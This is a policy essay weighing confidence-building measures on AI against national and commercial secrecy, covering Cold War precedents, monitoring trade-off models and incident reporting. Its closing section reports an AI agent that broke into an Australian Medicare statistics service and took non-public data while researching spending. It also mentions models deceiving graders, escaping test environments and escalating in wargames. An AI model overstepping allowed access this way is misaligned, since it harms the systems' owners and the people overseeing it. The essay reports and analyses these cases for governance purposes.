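# Reconciling Confidence-Building Measures on AI with National Economic and Strategic Interests

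## What confidence-building measures are and what they ask of states

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's conduct easier for other states to understand, or a crisis easier to manage, without limiting the state's weapons. Long-established examples include hotlines between leaders, advance notice of military exercises and invitations to observe them. The United States and the Soviet Union developed such measures after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and 35 states included them in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security in Europe. Researchers, AI companies and diplomats now propose similar measures for artificial intelligence, because an accident or a misunderstanding of what a machine is doing could bring two armed forces into conflict. Governments have moved slowly, partly because AI could also bring military advantage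 and economic growth, and partly because companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines military confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, reduce tension and build trust between countries. Trust is the most ambitious of these aims, and a measure can be useful without achieving it. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, both accepted that war might come. They shared an interest in ensuring that any war began by decision rather than by accident or misunderstanding, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

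### How CBMs differ from arms control and verification

Arms control, in the narrow sense, means agreed limits on weapons or their use. The New START treaty, for example, capped the nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. The hotline set no limits on weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) similarly distinguish CBMs, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which does so through limits and reductions.

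Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state does what it has declared or promised. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent instrument. Researchers are trying to read the inner workings of neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that current methods cannot produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

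A CBM can include inspection, as some of the European measures of 1986 did, but it need not. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that information exchanges can work without verification if they focus on how states behave rather than what they possess. This is more an argument than a finding, but it explains much of the appeal of CBMs for AI, where there is little that satellites can count.

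People use the term "CBM" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Romansky herself counts arms control among the CBMs that deal with capabilities. The wording matters in negotiations. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, many of the states that want a treaty insist that CBMs must not substitute for one, while Türkiye has asked for CBMs to come first. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, accepts that CBMs cannot replace binding agreements.

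### The main types

Most CBMs belong to one of five types, which can be ranked roughly by how much they require of states. Communication measures require the least. The 1963 hotline, for example, obliged neither side to reveal anything until a crisis came.

Notification requires a state to announce an activity in advance. The Helsinki Final Act called for early notice of exercises involving 25,000 or more military personnel, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Information exchange covers standing programmes as well as single events. For example, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have forms for declaring research laboratories, vaccine plants and outbreaks of infectious disease, although many states file them irregularly or not at all.

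Observation lets outsiders see military activities for themselves. Under the Vienna Document, the successor to Helsinki's military rules, governments agreed to admit observers to activities above a certain size. *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2012) gives this threshold as 13,000 troops.

In voluntary restraint, a state agrees to forgo something it could do. For example, the 1999 version of the Vienna Document limits how many very large exercises, such as those with more than 40,000 troops, a state may hold within three years. This is still a CBM because it does not limit the size of the army itself. Puscas observes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 UNIDIR study, that states have accepted such constraints more readily in bilateral and regional agreements than in worldwide ones.

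Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes basing AI measures on the 2011 Vienna Document, the most recent version. This is difficult because software, unlike troops and tanks, has no natural unit to count when setting a threshold for notification.

### The dangers that AI brings

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted a workshop whose proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), distinguish three ways AI could lead states into a conflict they did not want. In an accident, an AI system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a confrontation worse. In unintentional conflict, states fail to signal their intentions clearly because nobody can be sure how an algorithm will behave.

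In *AI and International Security*, Puscas uses "inadvertent" a little differently, to describe a deliberate act that the actor thought was harmless but the rival thought crossed a line. Her definition is more useful to diplomats because it traces the problem to a difference in the two sides' expectations, which talking can narrow.

An accident may start in a system that is not a weapon. Puscas imagines one that schedules the maintenance of fighter jets from sensor data. If it fails while the jets are on the ground, the air force loses some flying time, but if the fault shows up during a bombing exercise, people may die and a neighbouring state may have to judge whether what it saw was an accident.

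People can also trust a machine too much. Shoker and colleagues cite a case that predates modern AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians, after its Aegis combat system identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of another American ship nearby had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he did not pass on his view because he believed Aegis was more likely to be right.

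The danger most particular to autonomous machines is that other states will misread their actions. If an uncrewed vessel fires on another country's patrol boat, that country cannot tell whether political leaders ordered the shot, the vessel malfunctioned, or it followed its programming in a situation nobody had foreseen. Human crews create similar doubts, but CNAS points out that a human officer can understand an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which no AI system could do in 2021. Current models do interpret loosely worded orders, which weakens that part of the argument, but the patrol boat's government still cannot see what the machine understood or who approved its action. A commander also cannot recall a craft that has lost its radio link, even after a ceasefire.

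Horowitz and Scharre add that a military has a reason to cut testing short if it expects its rival to deploy first. The rival has the same reason, so both field less reliable systems than either would have chosen without the competition.

The evidence for this consists largely of scenarios, older analogies and simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, play national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models in 2025. These experiments show that such models can escalate, but give little idea of how often a fielded military system would. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been rare because people under great pressure have usually looked for a way out. Faster, automatic responses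 could leave them less time to find one.

### Three sets of proposals

Horowitz and Scharre published their list in January 2021 as ideas to examine, without endorsing any of them. The most developed is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet warships. States would agree on rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels when something went wrong. One practical advantage is that outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they cannot read its code. A state could also begin alone, by declaring that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on.

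Under other measures on the CNAS list, armed forces would mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show their level of autonomy, keep these craft out of agreed zones, and publish how they test military AI without revealing what the systems can do. The list also includes codes of conduct, joint civilian research on safety, and "Track II" talks between experts who do not represent their governments.

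Nuclear powers would promise that a human makes every launch decision and that no uncrewed bomber or submarine carries nuclear weapons. These promises come close to arms control, since they rule out uses of a technology. They are still closer to CBMs, probably because most signatories would be announcing a policy they already had and could later withdraw. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and wants an automatic means of retaliation, as the Soviet Union did when it built its partly automated Perimeter system.

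By August 2023 attention had moved from drones to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The most capable ones of their time are called frontier models. Participants in the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop wanted governments to extend crisis hotlines to AI, so that they could ask who or what had taken an action. Developers and states would share reports of failures and near misses. Developers would also publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Governments could commit to watermarks or signed records of origin for AI-generated material in diplomacy. Participants had in mind episodes like the fake video of March 2022 in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.

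The remaining proposals were cooperative: joint testing of models for dangerous abilities, tabletop crisis simulations, and shared datasets that help developers teach a model which requests to refuse. The participants acknowledged that they had not settled which events would count as an "incident", that outsiders would probably have trouble checking a system card, and that paraphrasing a text or compressing an image can remove some watermarks.

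For UNIDIR's 2024 study, Puscas drew up ten suggestions, including national AI strategies, shared testing practices, talks between militaries about doctrine, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and a new UN expert group on CBMs. In late May 2024, delegates from every UN regional group scored the options from 1 to 4, first for political acceptability and then for likely impact.

A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles for high-risk uses, which might include not using AI in some of them, scored highest for impact, at 3.6, and 3.2 for acceptability. The expert group came last on both scales, with 2.5 and 2.7. Delegates most favoured a step that each state could take at home, but expected the greatest impact from one that would bind states politically. However, regular military talks about scenarios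 that could escalate scored well on both scales, at 3.4 and 3.5. The gaps are also small, and Puscas warns that the scores do not represent the views of all UN members.

None of the three lists works out costs systematically, so one has to infer much of the burden from the design of each measure.

| Measure | Proposed by | What it discloses | Who bears the cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
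| Crisis hotline covering AI | Shoker and colleagues | Nothing in advance; in a crisis, who or what caused an act | Governments, which must staff the line and may have to admit a mistake | Misreading and escalation |
| Incident sharing | Shoker and colleagues | Failures, near misses and unexpected model behaviour | Developers, who expose weaknesses; whoever funds the database | Repeated accidents |
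| System cards | Shoker and colleagues | Intended uses, limits and test results of a model | Developers | Over-reliance and misreading |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | CNAS | Rules of behaviour and some planned deployments | Navies and air forces, which lose freedom of manoeuvre | Escalation after chance encounters |
| Markings on autonomous craft | CNAS | How much a craft decides for itself | Armed forces, which give up some ambiguity | Misreading |
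| Human control of nuclear launch | CNAS | That no automatic trigger exists | States that want guaranteed retaliation | Accidental nuclear war |
| Published testing practices | Puscas | How a state checks its systems | States with the best methods, which others can copy | Accidents from hasty deployment |
| Military talks on doctrine | Puscas | How forces expect to act in given scenarios | Armed forces, which reveal part of their thinking | Escalation and misreading |

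### Private builders and shared technology

A foreign ministry that signs up to incident sharing or system cards promises information that it may not have. Cold War governments seldom faced this problem, because the state that gave notice of a military exercise also commanded the troops. Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Companies weigh risks and rewards for themselves and may give national interests little weight. Shoker and colleagues point out that officials who do not know what AI exists within their own borders will struggle to reassure other countries about it. An agreement between governments on AI therefore also depends on contracts or laws that require companies to provide the information.

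AI is also a dual-use technology, with an unusually deep overlap between its civilian and military uses. The same kinds of chip can train a customer-service assistant and a system that sorts drone footage. Developers can adapt one general-purpose model for both jobs, and engineers can move between them using the same skills. Romansky observes that even an army that built its AI in-house would use the same techniques as civilian developers. Many armies will buy AI instead, and Fujimoto and Benz cite partnerships through which defence contractors are bringing frontier models into military products.

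This overlap makes it hard to decide what a measure should cover. Exchanging information only about "military AI" would leave out the commercial models from which much military capability will come, but including those models would bring a large part of the civilian economy into a security agreement. Chips are easier to track than software, which is one reason the United States has relied on export controls, or government limits on sales abroad, to deny rivals technology and slow them down. Those controls do little to make either side's conduct easier to interpret.

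### The interests at stake

Governments defend military advantage, the ability to fight at least as well as a rival, more openly than any other interest. In 2021 the ethics committee of the French defence ministry advised continuing research on autonomy in weapons, partly to counter what an enemy might build. Romansky describes the wider dilemma that some states will not accept limits while their rivals remain free of them.

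CBMs on AI also raise concerns about economic growth and market share because so much AI is civilian. In several interventions at the UNIDIR workshop, participants stressed AI's potential for economic and social development and warned that discussion of CBMs might focus too much on risk. Companies have a narrower concern about losing business. Some developers, for example, may avoid watermarks on images for fear of alienating customers. Romansky considers it a misconception that measures to limit harm must hold back innovation. The three sets of proposals include no estimate of the possible losses, so they cannot settle that disagreement.

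Company secrets include training methods, data and the weights of a model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A firm's interest in protecting them can differ from the state's. According to Shoker and colleagues, commercial laboratories are often willing to publish safety research but keep work that improves performance to themselves. A defence ministry may worry less about a firm's market position than about sharing a safety technique that would make a rival's weapons more reliable.

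States want freedom from foreign supervision, which means deciding what to build and how to control it without another state looking on. The UNIDIR scores on legal reviews, the checks by which a government decides whether a new weapon is lawful, reflected this wish. Delegates rated funding or training other countries' reviewers at 3.3 for acceptability, and publishing an outline of their own review process at 3.0. The same wish can lead a state to reject a measure that reveals nothing. The waters where autonomous vessels are most likely to clash are often claimed by two states, and a government that agrees to keep its vessels out may seem to be giving up its claim.

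## Why reassuring a rival can cost a military or economic lead

Much of the resistance to CBMs on AI comes from the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that reassures a rival can also help it compete or attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses this trade-off for agreements that limit weapons. CBMs set no such limits, but the same trade-off applies to any CBM that discloses information.

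### How much disclosure is enough, and how much is too much

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states seldom agree to cut their forces in step, even though doing so would save a great deal of money and keep the same balance of power. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They ask why states refuse to do so.

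Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also sees its layout, what else is there and how one might attack it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must therefore be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating is not worth trying. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

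In their model, state B could arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly step such as invasion, sanctions or a build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. A notices the investment with probability τ, which is higher if B admits monitors. Admitting monitors may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, written W(τ) because they depend on how much A can see.

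These assumptions set a floor and a ceiling for τ. At the floor, the punishment that B risks just outweighs what it hopes to gain by arming in secret. The ceiling is the highest τ for which

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here δ is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one, N is what B could expect from a conflict once it had new arms, and V is what B could expect without an agreement. The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace. The left-hand side is the sum of the value of the current period, A's payoff from turning on a state that has opened itself up, and B's payoff from shutting the monitors out and arming. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the agreement. When A's spies and satellites cannot reach the floor on their own, an agreement is possible only if the floor is no higher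 than the ceiling.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. The obstacle is the other information that monitoring reveals, so a way to hide that information can help an agreement more than greater trust would.

Confidence-building measures often need little monitoring. A hotline needs none, because nobody can cheat on it by building something in secret. A measure needs more monitoring when it depends on the truth of a declaration, such as a statement that no automatic system can launch nuclear weapons. The limit on what a state can safely reveal still applies to whatever a measure discloses.

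The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends on the object and its surroundings. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear bomb material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, which inspectors can visit without seeing much else. Weapons work is quick, needs little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to search many military bases.

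### What happened in Iraq, between the wars and in the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this largely to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots against him. Many American officials took this obstruction as proof that he still had weapons to hide.

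Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build and stood in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, because conscripts could be mobilized and civilian aircraft factories converted quickly. Britain resisted inspections, partly to hide its military shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing that Britain could help defend it against Germany.

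During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements when satellites could verify compliance, as with SALT I in 1972, or when negotiators found a less revealing form of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals' secrecy did more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

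These three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, though that figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much arming the trade-off caused. Officials in different countries and periods gave the trade-off as a reason in private, which is better evidence than public excuses would be. The ceiling is also partly a matter of judgement, since Soviet leaders changed their minds about it within a few years. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's (2026) summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

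The minimum is also a matter of judgement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

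### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two scales to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

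The two researchers classified 24 weapons technologies on both scales. Some technologies changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements met few obstacles of this kind. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
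| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements covered a narrow activity, with intrusive inspections where needed. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements emerged. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Their main example is the failure of Washington and Moscow to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Close inspection might have settled such doubts, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could expose other military and civilian secrets. Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, because the same equipment makes reactor fuel and bomb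 material. Governments still admit inspectors, since a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about tanks, ships or the rest of the economy.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, which the researchers classified themselves. One of the five, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but without a means of verification. Some outcomes also have more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of missile talks in the 1970s after a failure in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets.

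AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied, but they predict that it will fall in the dead zone, because the signs of military use would lie deep in software and because AI is spreading through both armed forces and civilian industry. Their study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which include much military AI, so the forecast rests on analogy. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, as the proposed rules for encounters between autonomous craft would do, but a state could then respond only after its rival had broken a rule.

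The case for placing AI elsewhere concerns how developers make the most capable models. Daley points out that a large training run uses thousands of advanced chips in buildings that need power and cooling, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew lessons from three types of nuclear agreement for AI development on this scale. A data centre is easier to find than a program, but finding one does not show whether the work inside is military. An agreement can avoid this problem by covering every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose.

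Such a rule has a loose precedent. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell military from civilian vehicles by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, at an enormous cost to their economies. A duty to declare large training runs would cost far less than a ban, but it would also burden civilian firms. It might also lose its value, since better algorithms can achieve more with the same computing power and some models gain abilities by computing for longer when answering a question.

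Large training runs therefore seem to fit better with warships and aircraft, which are visible but surrounded by secrets. The software in a drone or a logistics system remains in the dead zone. Visibility makes training runs easier to verify, but it does not protect the secrets around them. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis makes cheating easier to catch, but it also lets a rival infer more from the same records, perhaps years after receiving them. A government that foresees this will share less, which will lead the other side to request more information.

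Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that foreign governments judge a technology partly by how far a state can direct its companies and how closely its civilian industry works with its armed forces. American officials used to approve exports to China for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly strengthen its military. As they came to doubt they could tell the two apart, they moved towards restricting the whole country. Kot's evidence comes from one pair of states, but the argument explains why the same disclosure may reassure one foreign government and leave another suspicious.

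### An illustrative calculation

A government might weigh these considerations with a simple sum, accepting a measure if the risk it avoids is greater than the strategic and commercial losses combined. The numbers below are invented and have no natural unit.

| Measure | Risk avoided | Strategic loss | Commercial loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Shared test results | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 − (3 + 2) = 1 |
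| Data-centre inspection | 10 | 8 | 5 | 10 − (8 + 5) = −3 |

The government rejects only inspection, the measure that avoids the most risk, and it gains most on balance from the hotline, which avoids the least. A government that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to choose modest measures. A hostile government could also accept the hotline without losing much, so accepting it is not a costly signal, meaning an act that would do a hostile state too much harm to fake.

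Halving both losses would make the inspection worth 10 − (4 + 2.5) = 3.5, which is better than the hotline. Managed access is meant to reduce these losses by setting agreed limits on the inspection that let the host shield unrelated secrets. Alternatively, the original inspection would be acceptable if the government received something worth more than 3 in return, such as trade or technology.

The agreement must also pass the same test for the rival. Suppose the rival also loses 6.5 units from the improved inspection but avoids only 5 units of risk because it fears accidents less. It would be 1.5 units worse off, so it refuses, although the first state would gain 3.5. An extra benefit could still save the agreement if it were worth more than 1.5 units to the rival and the first state lost less than 3.5 units by providing it. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results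 of their formal model also hold when both states can arm.

The sum leaves out one part of that model. It uses a fixed value for the strategic loss, but the real loss depends on what the rival does with the information. A government may reject a measure even when the sum is positive, because it cannot be sure that the rival won't exploit what it learns.

### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

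Two models of technology races suggest that disclosure can harm everyone, not just the state that discloses, by encouraging developers to neglect safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

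The table gives their formulas for the risk of disaster when μ is small, followed by two numerical examples with two teams. The second example uses their formulas for larger μ where they apply.

| What each team knows | Risk when μ is small | e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 1 − μ/(en) | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | 82% | 33% |
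| Every team's | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 73% | 42% |

It is always safest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they cannot then tell whether cutting corners would help. That fairly described AI in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was, but it no longer fits well because developers now constantly measure their models against one another.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, so the danger is greatest if every team is weak and one of them must win. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but cuts them as the second-placed team gets closer. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in the first example, where enmity is moderate and capability counts for little, but more dangerous in the second example.

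In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They have two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 10.

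In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, so cutting corners gains little and a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to gamble. When m is high, a small lead settles the race, and two states that can see they are level will both sacrifice safety to get ahead. The researchers expect m to be low in new fields and to rise as the path to success becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American and British officials were confident that a bomb was possible.

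The other historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model but do not test it. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers use this as a case of danger from private information, and the space race after Sputnik as a case of danger from public information. But Sputnik was also launched in October 1957 and alarmed the same government, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

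### Do these results apply to reports of incidents?

Both models concern knowledge of capability. A hotline call about a stray drone, or a notice that operators have shut down a failed system, need not reveal how advanced the sender's AI is, so the finding that public knowledge can increase danger is not a reason to reject such measures. The models don't support these measures either, because neither includes a misread accident or a crisis between armed forces, which are the risks that hotlines address.

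Reports of safety incidents can also reveal a country's AI capabilities. If a government reports that a model broke out of a secure test environment, its rival learns that the model can do this. News of a serious setback may suggest that the leader's advantage is smaller than anyone thought. In a decisive race between hostile states, such knowledge leads both to cut corners on safety. Reports that give an incident's time, effect and remedy, but omit the model's size and test scores, would avoid much of this problem.

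Incident reports also provide evidence of how careful a rival is, which the models treat differently from capability. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that expects its rival to be careless has more reason to win the race itself, because the rival's victory would probably end in disaster, so it reduces its own precautions. Repeated alarming reports that offer no lessons could have this effect. Reports that explain how to prevent the fault might do the opposite by making safety easier to achieve, but neither model includes this effect, so the net effect is unknown.

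The case for sharing such lessons is stronger in a variant of the model where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, rather than only the winner's actions. The overall risk is higher in this variant because each state suffers from carelessness it does not control. This is closer to the present situation in AI, where many developers release powerful systems and an accident at any of them could affect the rest. A state then has a selfish reason to help its rival avoid accidents, as long as the help does not also make the rival's weapons more effective.

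### Why leaders and laggards value secrecy differently

A leader mainly wants to protect its methods. If it explains how it trained or tested a system, others can avoid the same expensive mistakes. Even showing that something is possible may persuade them to try it. But the leader may still be willing to advertise the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states sometimes demonstrate a capability to deter rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

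A laggard has fewer methods worth stealing but more weakness to hide, such as Britain's empty stores in 1932 or the missiles Khrushchev claimed but did not have. It also gains more from warning of what the other side is about to do. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance, and he expects both to want it only if neither believes that a short lead will become permanent. If a small lead could bring lasting dominance, the laggard would still welcome the warning, but the leader would be giving up time it could use to stay ahead.

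The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard with limited abilities, or one that is only moderately hostile to the leader, refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader far ahead of such a rival has less to fear from a reckless attempt to overtake it, so it needs less reassurance. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) show that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one kind of technology, although this also depends on the gap.

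A state that expects to close the gap has a further reason to wait, because a later agreement may reflect its greater strength. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States.

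## Reporting risks without giving away company and military secrets

Proposals for incident reports, shared safety tests and data centre visits often leave open the details that determine what a government or company would reveal, such as whether a report names the model or the customer.

### What a report, a test or a visit can reveal

Companies guard a model's weights most closely, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Incident reports don't need to include the weights, and foreign testers can often work without them by sending questions to the model over a network and reading its answers. This carries some risk, because a competitor with enough answers can train its own model to imitate the original.

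The tests can also be secret. Questions that measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are dangerous if the wrong people get them, and a developer that sees them beforehand can train its model to pass. The tester and the developer therefore each have information to keep from the other.

Training methods are more likely to leak through an explanation of what went wrong. If a laboratory reports that its model began to deceive human graders after the laboratory changed how it rewarded long tasks, engineers elsewhere learn both what to avoid and what the laboratory was trying to do. Naming customers can also reveal military secrets. A report that an AI system failed at a naval shipyard reveals to a rival navy that the shipyard uses it.

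A precise description of a security flaw helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. The description may also expose the company to claims for damages, especially if it records when staff first knew about the flaw. Company lawyers may therefore prefer a short, late report even when the engineers are willing to share more.

Visitors to a data centre might count the chips, see how they are connected and estimate how much power the site could draw. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider such facts less sensitive than a record of what the chips were doing, which would contain model weights, data and code. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the paper points out that the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same danger and still told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

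### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) bases this account on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

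OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

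The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it wrote to the agency, and nine more within the Australian government. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29-day delay. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a staffed contact point might have shortened the one within the government.

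Australia is an American ally and the damage was slight. If the agent had entered a ministry's computers in a country hostile to the United States, officials there might have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines and used a crisis hotline to ask Washington about it. In July an American official could have truthfully denied knowing of any such operation, but could not have explained the intrusion, because OpenAI had not yet recorded it. Governments can use a hotline to explain such incidents to each other only after companies have reported them to their own governments.

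The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an official inquiry into the breach. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures to respond to malicious attacks, so officials did not consider the wider implications early enough. The review calls for prompt, detailed reports from developers, who can see more of what their models do than anyone else can.

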